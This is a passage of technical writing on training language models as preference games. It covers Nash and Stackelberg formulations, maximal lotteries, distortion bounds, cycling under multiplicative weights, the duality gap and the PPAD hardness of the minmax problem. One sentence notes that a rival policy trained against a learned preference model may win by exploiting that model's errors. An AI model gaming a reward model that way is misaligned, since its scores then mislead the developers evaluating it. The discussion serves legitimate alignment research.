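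Whether a fixed opponent is enough depends on what the developer wants. If the new model only needs to beat the last release, that release is the fixed opponent, and IPO has the right objective. If the payoff is additive, the choice of opponent doesn't matter. But when preferences are cyclic, beating the old model is little evidence of how the new one will do against others, and training repeatedly with each new model as the next μ can lead around the cycle. Updating μ continually during training, as online IPO does, turns the problem back into a game.

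### Replying to an answer already given

In the game both players answer at the same time. The problem becomes easier for the second player if it sees the first player's answer y, because P(y' ≻ y) is then an ordinary reward for the reply y'. With a KL penalty, the best distribution of replies is

ω(y'|y) = π_ref(y') exp(P(y' ≻ y)/β)/Z(y).

A single language model can learn these distributions for every y if its prompt contains the question, the first answer and an instruction to improve that answer. Two recent proposals use such a reply model in different ways.

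Koriyama and Liang apply it again and again. They start from a response drawn from the reference policy, replace it with a reply drawn from ω, reply to that reply, and so on. The sequence is a Markov chain, which means that each response depends only on the one before, and its long-run distribution satisfies

π(y') = Σ_y π(y) ω(y'|y).

This is a fixed-point condition like the equilibrium's, but it is linear in π, and repeated sampling is enough to solve it. Koriyama and Liang prove that each step multiplies the distance to the solution by at most the smaller of D/β and 1 − exp(−2D/β), where D is the additive defect. For the three-judge cycle, this bound is 0.17 when β = 1 and 0.96 when β = 0.1.

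The long-run distribution and the equilibrium nearly coincide if D/β is small, but otherwise they may not. With the reference policy (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and β = 0.1, the chain settles at about (0.383, 0.292, 0.325), whereas the equilibrium computed earlier is (0.419, 0.230, 0.352). This difference is modest, but adding a fourth response can make it extreme. Suppose B, C and D form a cycle with two-thirds majorities, and 51% of judges prefer A to each of them. With a uniform reference and β = 0.001, the equilibrium puts more than 99.9% of its probability on A. The chain leaves A about once in 7,300 steps and then almost never returns, because from any response in the cycle it is far more likely to move to the one preferred by two-thirds of judges than to A. Its long-run distribution therefore puts almost no probability on A, even though a majority prefers A to every other response.

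*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* turns the exchange into a leader-follower game. The follower sees the leader's answer before replying, and the leader chooses its policy knowing this. Without penalties, the value of an answer y to the leader is its result against the best reply, the minimum over y' of P(y ≻ y'). This value does not depend on how often the leader gives y, so it can serve as a reward. In principle, a developer could train the follower first and then the leader, each by minimisation.

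But the formulation is still a two-level max-min problem, because the leader's reward is unknown until the follower has learned to reply well to every answer the leader might give. In practice, *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* trains both together and has the follower learn faster than the leader, five times faster in the best run. Its convergence guarantee covers the average of the policies from training but not the final policy.

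Without KL penalties, the leader gains nothing from randomising. If the three types of judge make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population, the leader always answers y₃, the favourite of the largest group. The win rate of y₃ never falls below 0.4, while those of the other two responses can fall to 0.3. The equilibrium mixes the three responses in proportions 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which guarantees a higher win rate of at least 0.5.

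The follower can also be used to revise an answer that a user rejects. In the cycle with equal groups, a user who keeps drawing from the uniform equilibrium needs three answers on average to see their favourite, or two if each new answer is the one that beats the last. In an experiment with a model of 0.5 billion parameters, the leader's answers tied with those of a model trained towards the Nash equilibrium, according to a learned preference model. The follower's revisions beat the Nash-trained model's answers 59.4% of the time, but required generating a second answer. Asking the Nash-trained model to revise its own answers brought no improvement, so the follower's training seems to matter.

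### What the equilibrium offers in return

Voting theorists call the equilibrium without a KL penalty a maximal lottery. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, credits the idea to Germain Kreweras (1965) and Peter Fishburn (1984), and cites a 2016 proof that it is the only probabilistic voting rule that satisfies a certain pair of consistency conditions. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) tested the idea on a language model that had to name a colour. When the preferences among three colours formed a cycle, the trained model named each about 33% of the time.

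If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always selects it, because any policy that sometimes gives another answer loses on average to one that always gives the winner. In the earlier example with majorities of 51%, 51% and 90%, the equilibrium is therefore to always answer A, even though the reward model ranked B above A. When no single response beats all others, there is still a Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat everything outside it. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the equilibrium uses only responses from the Smith set if no pair is tied.

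These properties can hold even when the preference model has a good deal of error. Shi, Liu and colleagues prove that the game still selects the Condorcet winner if the learned model gets every majority right and treats a response compared with itself as a tie, no matter how wrong its percentages are. The Smith set result also requires the model's probabilities for the two orders of a pair to sum to 1, which the architectures of several preference models in use do not guarantee.

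A separate line of work measures how satisfied the judges are with the result. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each judge has a private utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses by a personal Bradley-Terry model, preferring y to y' with probability σ(k(u(y) − u(y'))), where a larger k means more decisive choices. The judges' average preferences may not fit a Bradley-Terry model, even though each individual's do. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

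For the equilibrium, the distortion is

(k/2) (1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k)),

which is close to k/2 when k is large. At k = 5 it is 2.53, so the policy is sure of at least 39% of the best possible average utility. If each judge contributes only one comparison, no method can guarantee more when there are many responses.

The proof is short. The equilibrium policy π* wins at least half its contests against every rival, including π_u, the policy with the highest average utility. A win rate is an average of sigmoids, and Gölz and colleagues bound the sigmoid by straight lines to show that

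P(π* ≻ π_u) − 1/2 ≤ k (L U(π*) − ℓ U(π_u)),

where U is average utility, L = 1/4 is the slope of the sigmoid at zero, and ℓ = (σ(k) − 1/2)/k is its average slope between 0 and k. The left-hand side is at least zero, so U(π_u)/U(π*) is at most L/ℓ, which is the formula above. The argument still works when both policies must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference.

Without a KL limit, the distortion of reward-based training is at least about k and at most the square of the equilibrium's distortion. With a KL limit, it can grow exponentially in k. In the example that proves this, almost all comparisons involve a response c that the reference policy hardly ever gives. The KL limit keeps c rare, so training has to choose between a and b. It picks b because b does better against c, although a has a far higher average utility. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently,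 the distortion of reward-based training is unbounded.

These are worst cases, and the exponential one occurs only when the distribution of responses in the comparisons differs greatly from the reference policy's. When the two distributions agree, Gölz and colleagues know only that the distortion is at least about k. The equilibrium still has the better guarantee in that case, by a factor of about two for large k.

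### Objections to the equilibrium

The distortion bound partly answers Koriyama and Liang's complaint that the objective is too pessimistic. The worst-case opponent can be any policy, including the one people would have liked best, so guarding against it also guards against having missed that policy. The proof uses this fact. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot, in general, identify that policy, so some caution is reasonable. But a guarantee for the worst population of judges doesn't mean better results for a typical one.

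The equilibrium also does not protect a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, but a few badly need to. If the assistant can only mention the grant or omit it, omitting it is the Condorcet winner because the majority prefers it, and the unpenalised equilibrium omits it just as a reward maximiser would. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not help, because they record which response each user prefers but not by how much.

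*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* objects to randomised answers, which may be unacceptable where users need consistency. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium has to be random only when there is no Condorcet winner, and in that case every fixed answer loses to some other answer by a majority. A developer who needs a fixed answer can adopt the leader's rule and accept that loss. With a KL penalty, reward-based policies are random too.

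Others want a more random policy. If 51% of judges prefer y₁ to y₂, the unpenalised equilibrium policy always outputs y₁, even though 49% prefer y₂. Under the Bradley-Terry model, preference matching would instead give each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), so y₂ would appear 49% of the time. Shi, Liu and colleagues consider games whose payoff depends smoothly on the preference probability of each pair and not on the number of possible responses. They prove that no such payoff makes the preference-matching policy the only equilibrium for every set of scores.

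The theorem covers games without a KL penalty, so adding one can avoid its conclusion. With log-odds as the payoff, a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the penalised equilibrium is exactly proportional to exp(r(y)). But no real language model is a uniform reference policy, and with log-odds under the Bradley-Terry model the two players' problems separate, so the developer could have reached the same policy by minimisation alone.

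## Why does gradient descent fail on a minmax problem?

Gradient descent trains nearly every deep learning model by moving each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Its natural extension to a minmax problem, in which one player descends while the other ascends, fails to find the equilibrium even on the simplest saddle point.

### Two numbers and their product

Let f(x, y) = xy. The first player chooses x to make f small, and the second chooses y to make it large. The solution is x = y = 0, because if either number is zero, the other player cannot change f. The slope of f is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so one simultaneous step of size η gives

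x_new = x − ηy,  y_new = y + ηx.

When we square both and add them, the cross terms cancel:

x_new² + y_new² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

The squared distance from the solution therefore grows at every step, from any starting point except the solution. With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, so after 1,000 steps the distance has grown by a factor of 1.01^500, or about 145. Ordinary descent on x²/2 with the same step size shrinks the distance by a tenth per step, leaving less than 10^−45 of the original distance after 1,000 steps.

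Each step is at a right angle to the line from the solution to the current point, so it always ends farther from the solution than it started. Smaller steps increase the distance less but never reduce it. If the developer cuts η to 0.01 and takes ten times as many steps, the distance grows by a factor of 1.65 instead of 145.

Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, use this example to explain why generative adversarial networks are hard to train. In these systems, one network learns to produce images that a second network mistakes for real ones. The paper also considers players who take turns, so that the second responds to the first player's new position. Then x² + y² − ηxy stays constant. With η = 0.1, the players circle the solution without ever reaching it, and their distance from it varies by about 5%. According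 to *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021), people who train these networks mostly update the two in turn.

The product xy is relevant to language models because the three-judge cycle contains it. The uniform mixture ties with every policy, so only the two players' deviations from it affect the win rate. Each deviation has two free coordinates, p and q for the first player and p' and q' for the second. With suitable axes, the win rate minus 1/2 is 0.289(pq' − qp'), which is two copies of the product game, one in p and q' and the other in q and p'.

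### Multiplicative weights on the three-judge cycle

Probabilities have to stay positive and sum to 1, so a more natural update for a policy is multiplicative weights:

π_new(y) = π(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π)) / Z.

Responses that do well against the current policy gain probability, and the rest lose it. This is the penalised reward problem introduced earlier, with β = 1/η and the current policy as both the reference and the opponent. A developer who repeatedly trains a model against its own answers and makes the result the new reference is at least approximately following this rule.

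Suppose the policy starts at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and η = 6. As in the earlier pool with these proportions, y₃ has the highest win rate and y₂ the lowest, so the first update moves probability mostly from y₂ to y₃.

| Update | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | KL divergence of the policy from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.057 |
| 1 | 0.492 | 0.192 | 0.316 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.157 | 0.418 | 0.094 |
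| 3 | 0.318 | 0.152 | 0.530 | 0.123 |
| 6 | 0.091 | 0.400 | 0.510 | 0.232 |
| 9 | 0.142 | 0.755 | 0.103 | 0.403 |
| 12 | 0.663 | 0.310 | 0.027 | 0.634 |
| 15 | 0.832 | 0.028 | 0.139 | 0.807 |
| 20 | 0.046 | 0.023 | 0.931 | 1.210 |

The policy's most likely response changes from y₁ to y₃ at the third update, to y₂ at the seventh and back to y₁ at the twelfth. Each time, the new response is the one that beats the previous one. The policy also becomes more extreme. At update 20 it answers y₃ 93% of the time, but by update 24 y₂ has become more likely than y₃.

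The last column, KL(π* ‖ π), increases with every update, whatever the step size. One update changes it by log Z minus η times the win rate of π* against π. Subtracting 1/2 from all win rates doesn't affect the update, and it makes the second term zero because the equilibrium ties with every policy in this game. That leaves log Z, where Z is now the average of exp(η(P(y ≻ π) − 1/2)) over the policy's own responses. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, and the exponent here averages to zero because a policy ties with itself. So log Z is at least zero, and it is zero only at the equilibrium.

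*Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) proves more generally that in any two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every strategy, small constant steps drive the players towards the boundary, where some probability is close to zero. In continuous time the players would orbit the equilibrium at a constant divergence from it, but each discrete step adds a small outward error, and the errors accumulate. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (2018) shows that players also move away from the equilibrium when the step size decreases over time.

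Training methods for language models behave the same way on small examples. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) tested several on three responses that beat one another in a cycle, with majorities of 90%, 90% and 80%. Repeated IPO circled the equilibrium without approaching it. This was expected, because fully minimising the IPO loss amounts to one multiplicative-weights update. Repeated DPO did worse. Each round produced a policy that almost always gave one response, and the next round's comparisons favoured the response that beat it, so the policy kept jumping around the cycle.

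None of this happens if one response beats all the others, which makes it a Condorcet winner. For a network of models that each follow an update of this kind, Vojnović proves that any policy starting close enough to a Condorcet winner converges to it. If there is no Condorcet winner and there are no ties, policies near one that always gives the same response move away from it. So how often developers meet this problem depends on how often real preferences lack a clear winner.

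### Why the average still converges

The policies in the table circle the equilibrium, so their average should lie somewhere near the middle. A short argument makes this precise for any preference function. Let u_t(y) = P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2 be the advantage of response y over the policy at update t. Taking logarithms of the update rule gives

η u_t(y) = log π_(t+1)(y) − log π_t(y) + log Z_t.

When we add this up over T updates, all the policy terms cancel except the first and the last. The last is the logarithm of a probability, so it is at most zero. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, shows that log Z_t is at most η²/8. Dividing by ηT gives

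(1/T) Σ u_t(y) ≤ log(1/π_1(y))/(ηT) + η/8.

The win rate is linear in the opponent's probabilities, so the left-hand side equals the advantage of y over the average of the T policies. With enough updates and a small enough η, we can make the right-hand side as small as we like, so no response beats the average policy by more than that small amount.

The left-hand side, maximized over all y, is known in online learning as the learner's average regret, the average amount by which the best single response would have outscored the learner against the same opponents. Any algorithm whose average regret tends to zero could replace multiplicative weights here. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) shows that one such learner playing against itself is enough. Two copies that start from the same policy and follow the same rule in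 a symmetric game would stay identical, so the developer needs to train only one network.

In the three-judge cycle, the average of the first 24 policies is (0.332, 0.247, 0.421). No rival beats it more than 51.5% of the time, whereas the best rival beats the last of those 24 policies 61.8% of the time. With η = 0.1 and 10,000 updates, the bound guarantees that no rival beats the average more than 50.3% of the time. (All win rates in this game lie between 1/3 and 2/3, which reduces the term η/8 to η/72.)

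The step size has to suit the length of the run. Cheung points out that with a constant step, the usual analysis shows only that the regret falls to about the size of the step, not that the average converges. Averaging also works only if the iterates stay bounded. Gidel and colleagues show that in the product game with simultaneous steps, the average diverges along with the iterates. Policies don't have this problem because probabilities are bounded.

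### Why developers do not deploy the average

The average policy is a mixture of the T saved networks. To answer a prompt, a server would choose one of them at random and use it for the whole response. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 1,000 saved versions would need 14 terabytes. Liu and colleagues knew of nobody who had served a language model this way. A developer could train one new network to imitate the mixture, but that would require another training run, which would introduce its own errors.

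The average also includes the early policies, which are often poor. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) notes that this can make the average converge more slowly than the last iterate in standard benchmark games. Averaging is easy only when the policy is a short list of numbers. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) proposes a method where this is the case. It samples N responses to a prompt and looks for the equilibrium among them, leaving the network unchanged.

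A running average of the networks' weights takes no more memory than one model, but it produces a different policy from the mixture. The simplest possible network has one parameter per response, equal to the logarithm of its probability. If two such networks have policies (0.900, 0.001, 0.099) and (0.001, 0.900, 0.099), their mixture is (0.4505, 0.4505, 0.099). Averaging their parameters and rescaling gives about (0.19, 0.19, 0.62), so the third response becomes the most likely, though neither policy favours it. In a deep network, the weights are related to the probabilities even less directly.

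Munos and colleagues tried weight averaging as a rough approximation to the mixture when training models to summarise text. A much larger model judged the summaries. The averaged network beat the final one in 65.9% of comparisons with the slower of two averaging rates, and in 48.0% with the faster rate. Weight averaging can therefore help, but the no-regret argument doesn't explain why, because it applies only to the mixture.

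For these reasons, most researchers working on language models look for algorithms whose last iterate converges, such as those that add a penalty or anticipate the opponent's next move.

### A training curve that stays flat

In reward-based training, a falling loss means that the optimisation is working. The corresponding number in self-play is the policy's win rate against itself, which is 1/2 for every policy, including the untrained model, the equilibrium and all those in the table above, so plotting it doesn't show whether training is working.

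Other comparisons can mislead developers. The next table gives the win rates of four policies from the same run and that of the best possible rival.

| Update | Against itself | Against the previous policy | Against the starting policy | Best rival's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 51.0% | 51.6% | 53.5% |
| 9 | 50% | 51.5% | 47.3% | 60.9% |
| 12 | 50% | 53.2% | 48.8% | 55.9% |
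| 20 | 50% | 51.2% | 53.8% | 64.8% |

Every policy beats its predecessor, because each update maximises the win rate against the previous policy minus a penalty, and leaving the policy unchanged would score exactly 1/2. But after nine updates, the policy loses to the one it started from. The win rate against the starting policy is also an unreliable measure of progress, since it is highest at update 20, when the policy is the easiest of the four to beat.

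Only the last column measures what the developer wants. The usual summary of it is the duality gap, which Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, write for a preference game as

gap(π) = 2 max_y [P(y ≻ π) − 1/2].

The factor of 2 appears because the definition adds up what a best-responding opponent could gain in each of the two roles. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when π is an equilibrium. For the four policies in the table, it is 0.071, 0.217, 0.118 and 0.295. For the average of all policies so far, it equals the two players' total regret divided by T, which *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves for a broader class of games. A bound on regret therefore guarantees a small gap for the average policy, but not for the last one.

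To measure the gap directly, a developer has to find the best reply among all possible responses to each prompt. This is trivial with three responses but infeasible with more than 10^510, so the developer has to train a rival policy each time they measure the gap. If the policy under test stays frozen, the rival's win rate against it is an ordinary reward, and training the rival is the kind of optimisation described at the beginning.

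Researchers who build game-playing programs already test them by training opponents to beat them. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) used search and reinforcement learning to train opponents that learned to exploit even an AlphaZero-type agent, from the family of programs known for superhuman chess and Go. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes training separate opponents against fixed checkpoints of a liar's poker program to see whether it was becoming harder to beat. Ratings from ordinary matches are a poor substitute for this test. In a two-player game studied in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents chosen for their high Elo ratings lost 91% to 96% of matches to an opponent trained specifically against them.

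A trained rival gives only a lower bound on the gap, because a better rival might have won more often. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) therefore trains three rivals with different algorithms and reports the strongest result. With language models, the rival learns from a preference model and may win by exploiting that model's mistakes, with answers no human judge would prefer. A large measured gap may therefore come from flaws in the preference model rather than in the policy.

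Minimising the gap directly would still involve an opponent. *ApproxED* (2023) approximately minimises the gap in games with continuous strategies and reports better results than earlier methods, but it has to learn best replies alongside the strategies.

### Early stopping and tuning

Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint from just before a model starts to get worse. In the three-judge run, the best rival's win rate dips each time the lead changes, to 53.5% at update 3, 54.6% at update 7 and 55.9% at update 12. The best checkpoint is the one at update 3, but a developer could identify it only by measuring the gap at every update. The gap can fluctuate even when training is going well. Chen and colleagues saw noise in it for an algorithm that they prove converges. They base their analysis instead on the divergence from the equilibrium, which a developer cannot compute without already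 knowing the equilibrium.

Tuning has the same problem. To choose a learning rate for a reward model, a developer tries several and keeps the one with the lowest loss on held-out data. In a game, comparing five learning rates at ten checkpoints each would require training 50 rivals, one for each checkpoint. Even then, the differences may be hard to see, since it takes about 10,000 independent comparisons to tell a win rate of 51% from 50% with reasonable confidence.

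Freezing the opponent would make the loss change during training again, but *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) found that it can give worse results. In safety training of a model with 2 billion parameters, a version without self-play did worse after all its training than the self-play version did after the first of three rounds. The paper attributes this to the model overfitting to its opponent, much as a reward-trained model can overfit to its reward model.

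A compromise that takes less computation is to test each checkpoint against a panel of other models. Liu and colleagues did this while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters for up to 42 iterations, each of which took about five hours on eight GPUs. Their panel consisted of the best checkpoints from seven training methods. Repeated IPO improved fastest over the first six iterations, then fell behind the other methods while its answers grew rapidly longer. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the method's instability. The panel results cannot establish whether the model was circling an equilibrium or had merely learned that the preference model favored long answers. Liu and colleagues also could not have used the panel to decide when to stop, because most of its members came from the runs being compared and did not exist until those runs were well under way.

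## How hard is the minmax problem in the worst case?

A problem is hard in the worst case if every algorithm needs a lot of work on at least some instances, so the failure of one algorithm does not show that a problem is hard. How much work researchers can prove necessary for a preference game depends on whether the policy is a list of probabilities or the output of a neural network. Minimisation also gets harder when a network replaces the list, so we should compare each minmax problem with a minimisation problem that uses the same kind of policy.

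### A table of responses

Suppose a prompt has N possible responses and the developer knows the preference probability for every pair. If scores explain the preferences, the developer only has to find the highest of N numbers. Without scores, the equilibrium is the solution of a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. The unknowns are the N probabilities π(y) and the win rate v that the policy guarantees:

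maximise v subject to Σ_y π(y) P(y ≻ y') ≥ v for every y', π(y) ≥ 0 and Σ_y π(y) = 1.

N constraints now represent the opponent, one for each response it could give. These are enough because, as before, the opponent gains nothing by mixing responses. In the three-judge cycle, where v is 1/2, the constraints for y₁, y₂ and y₃ simplify to π(y₃) ≥ π(y₂), π(y₁) ≥ π(y₃) and π(y₂) ≥ π(y₁). Only the uniform mixture satisfies all three.

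Linear programmes belong to the class P of problems solvable in polynomial time, meaning that some algorithm's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Leonid Khachiyan proved this in 1979 with the ellipsoid method. That method needs more arithmetic operations when the numbers in the problem have more digits, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on how many variables and constraints there are. In October 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) still called the existence of such an algorithm for linear programmes an outstanding open question. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI answered it with such an algorithm on 24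 November. The new algorithm makes little difference to preference games, because preference probabilities need only a few digits.

Finding an approximate equilibrium of the game takes hardly more time than finding the highest score. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, cite a 1995 result by Grigoriadis and Khachiyan that, for a fixed accuracy, the time needed is roughly proportional to N, although the table has N² entries. Finding the highest of N unsorted scores also takes time proportional to N.

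The main obstacle is the size of N, the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 1.2 × 10^51 possible responses of just ten tokens, so nobody can write down the table or even the list of scores. Reward-based training has the same difficulty but still works, because the optimiser finds high-scoring responses without checking every one. That suggests using the same optimiser to solve the game.

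### When best responses are free

Hazan and Koren study how much such an optimiser would help. They assume that each player has an oracle, an imaginary procedure that returns the best response to any mixture of the opponent's moves in a single time step. A second oracle returns the payoff for any pair of moves, also in one step. They prove that solving a zero-sum game with N moves per player still takes time of order √N in the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds even for randomised algorithms, and even if payoffs range from 0 to 1 and an error of 1/4 is acceptable. They also give an algorithm that matches this bound. Without the best-response oracle, the time is of order N.

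They contrast this with statistical learning, where the task is to choose, from N candidate rules, one that predicts well on random examples. There, an oracle that finds the best candidate for any set of examples reduces the time to order log N. When scores explain all preferences, a game needs only one oracle call, because the oracle returns the highest-scoring response whatever the opponent does.

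| Task, for ten-token responses | Order of time | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Find the highest-scoring response, with the oracle | 1 | 1 |
| Statistical learning, with the oracle | log N | 118 |
| Solve a zero-sum game, with the oracle | √N | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Solve a zero-sum game, without the oracle | N | 1.2 × 10^51 |

At a billion steps per second, √N steps would take about a billion years.

The theorem covers zero-sum games in general. Preference games are symmetric, which might make them easier, but a standard construction limits how much easier they can be. Take any zero-sum game with M moves for each player. In the new game, each player chooses a pair of moves, one for each role in the old game. They then play the old game twice, swapping roles, and average the results. The new game is symmetric and has N = M² moves. A best response in it is a pair of best responses in the old game, so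 two calls to the old oracles find one. An algorithm for symmetric games would therefore also solve the old game, which takes time of order √M, or N^(1/4). For ten-token responses, that is about 6 trillion steps, even if the developer accepts a policy that some rival beats 62.5% of the time. The true figure for preference games may be higher.

Training may still be feasible despite these numbers, because the oracle in the theorem returns only one response per call, while a multiplicative-weights update changes the probabilities of all N responses at once. By the regret bound given earlier, about 23,500 exact updates from a uniform start would ensure that no ten-token response beats the average policy more than 55% of the time. Nobody can perform these updates exactly for so many responses, but a neural network can approximate them, because a change in its weights affects similar responses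 together. Hazan and Koren's bound concerns games without any such structure, and they note that time polynomial in log N is enough for many structured problems. Their bound rules out a general method that solves every preference game quickly using calls to a reward optimiser and no other information about the game.

### Gradient steps on smooth problems

Training changes a policy in small gradient steps, so counting those steps is a more natural measure of work than counting oracle calls. The theory is most complete for smooth convex problems. Suppose a function's gradient changes at a rate of at most L, and the function curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction. The ratio κ = L/μ is called the condition number. When κ is large, the function resembles a long, narrow valley, where steps small enough for the steep sides make slow progress along the floor.

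Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin established the basic lower bounds for minimisation around 1980, and Yurii Nesterov's accelerated gradient method of 1983 matches them. For saddle points, Yuyuan Ouyang and Yangyang Xu proved a lower bound in 2018 for problems that may have flat directions, and Junyu Zhang, Mingyi Hong and Shuzhong Zhang proved one in 2019 for problems with a finite condition number. The table gives the number of steps needed to reach accuracy ε, leaving out constant factors and assuming both players have the same condition number.

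| Problem | Convex minimisation | Convex-concave saddle point |
|---|---|---|
| With flat directions | 1/√ε | 1/ε |
| With condition number κ | √κ log(1/ε) | κ log(1/ε) |
| Example: κ = 10,000 and ε = 10^−6 | about 1,400 | about 138,000 |

An example shows where the extra factor of √κ comes from. Let x and y be vectors, and let

f(x, y) = (μ/2)|x|² + xᵀAy − (μ/2)|y|²,

where x minimises, y maximises, and the matrix A couples the two with strengths between 0 and L. The best reply to x is y = Aᵀx/μ. Substituting it removes the opponent and leaves an ordinary minimisation problem:

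(μ/2)|x|² + |Aᵀx|²/(2μ).

The curvature of this function ranges from μ to μ + L²/μ, so its condition number is 1 + κ². Eliminating the opponent has therefore roughly squared the condition number. The number of steps the accelerated method needs grows with the square root of the condition number, so it now takes about κ steps instead of √κ.

The gap is between the best methods for each problem. Plain gradient descent without acceleration also takes about κ log(1/ε) steps to minimise a function, so an engineer who uses it for reward-based training already needs about as many steps as the best saddle-point methods. The lower bounds also assume that the problem has more parameters than the algorithm takes steps, which is realistic for a language model with billions of weights. For smaller convex-concave problems, other methods need far fewer gradients at high accuracy. Bernasconi, Castiglioni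 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* that a number polynomial in the dimension and log(1/ε) is enough.

In a preference game, the KL penalty provides the curvature. The payoff differs from its value at a tie by at most 1/2, so 1/(2β) acts as the condition number if we measure distances between policies in the way that suits the penalty. It is 5 when β = 0.1 and 500 when β = 0.001, so a weaker penalty makes the game harder to solve. The penalised reward problem does not have this difficulty when the policy is a list of probabilities, because applying its formula once, exactly, gives the optimum for any β.

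### Stationary points and neural networks

The win rate is linear in the policy's probabilities but not in the neural network weights that a developer adjusts to produce them, so the minmax problem is no longer convex-concave when training adjusts the weights. Reward-based training is also non-convex in the weights. No efficient algorithm finds the global minimum of every non-convex function, so the usual theoretical target is an approximate stationary point, where the gradient is nearly zero and no small change improves the loss much.

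If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and its gradient changes at a rate of at most 1, gradient descent always reaches a point where the gradient is no longer than ε. A step of size 1 lowers the loss by at least half the squared length of the gradient, so each step lowers it by more than ε²/2 while the gradient is longer than ε. Since the loss cannot fall below zero, there can be at most 2/ε² such steps. For ε = 0.01 the limit is 20,000 steps, however many parameters the network has.

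In a minmax problem, a stationary point is a pair of parameter vectors at which neither player can improve its result much by making a small change. At least one such point always exists. The argument for descent fails here because it relies on a quantity that falls with every step, and one player's progress can undo the other's. For years, it was unknown whether a better algorithm could find a stationary point in polynomially many steps.

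### PPAD

The answer depends on a complexity class called PPAD. Its defining problem, End-of-the-Line, concerns a graph with 2^n nodes. Each node has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. The graph is far too large to list, so a small circuit computes any given node's neighbours. Given the start of one line, the task is to find the end of that line or either end of any other. A solution must exist because every line in a finite graph must end. But following the line may take almost 2^n steps, which is about 10^30 when n = 100.

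PPAD contains the problems that an algorithm can translate into End-of-the-Line in polynomial time. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD translates into it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. The best-known PPAD-complete problem is finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game whose payoffs need not sum to zero.

Nobody has proved that PPAD-complete problems lack polynomial-time algorithms. Such a proof would also show that P differs from NP, which remains open. But there is indirect evidence. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites several papers that derive the hardness of PPAD from cryptographic assumptions, such as the difficulty of solving systems of linear equations with random errors.

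### Symmetric solutions

The first hardness result that closely fits preference games came in March 2025. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) studies antisymmetric problems, in which f(x, y) = −f(y, x). The win rate minus 1/2 has this property when both players use the same kind of network. The paper proves that finding a symmetric stationary point, one with x = y, is PPAD-complete, even if f is quadratic.

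The proof starts from the symmetric equilibria of two-player games whose payoffs need not sum to zero. A short calculation shows how a minmax problem can contain such a game. Let R be the payoff matrix of any symmetric game, so that a player with mixed strategy x gets xᵀRy against y. Split R into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part K, and define

f(x, y) = ½xᵀSx − ½yᵀSy + xᵀKy,

where x now maximises and y minimises. Swapping x and y reverses the sign of f, as required. At a point where both players use x, the gradient for the first player is Sx + Kx = Rx. This is the vector of payoffs that each pure strategy would get against x in the original game. The point is therefore stationary exactly when x is a best response to itself in that game, and finding such an x is PPAD-hard.

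The squared terms in S make the problem hard. In a preference game, they can appear if x is a vector of network weights, but not if x is the policy itself, because the win rate is linear in each policy.

Anagnostides and colleagues conclude that no symmetric dynamics can always reach a stationary point in polynomial time unless PPAD equals P. Dynamics are symmetric when both players follow the same algorithm, as they do when one network is trained against itself.

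They also prove PPAD-completeness for symmetric games between two teams of three, where teammates share a goal but choose their moves independently. Such a game is equivalent to a preference game between very simple language models, which write three-token responses and draw each token independently of the other two. Each position in the response is a team member, and the tokens are its moves. Even for these models, it is PPAD-complete to find a policy that cannot improve against itself by changing the distribution at any one position.

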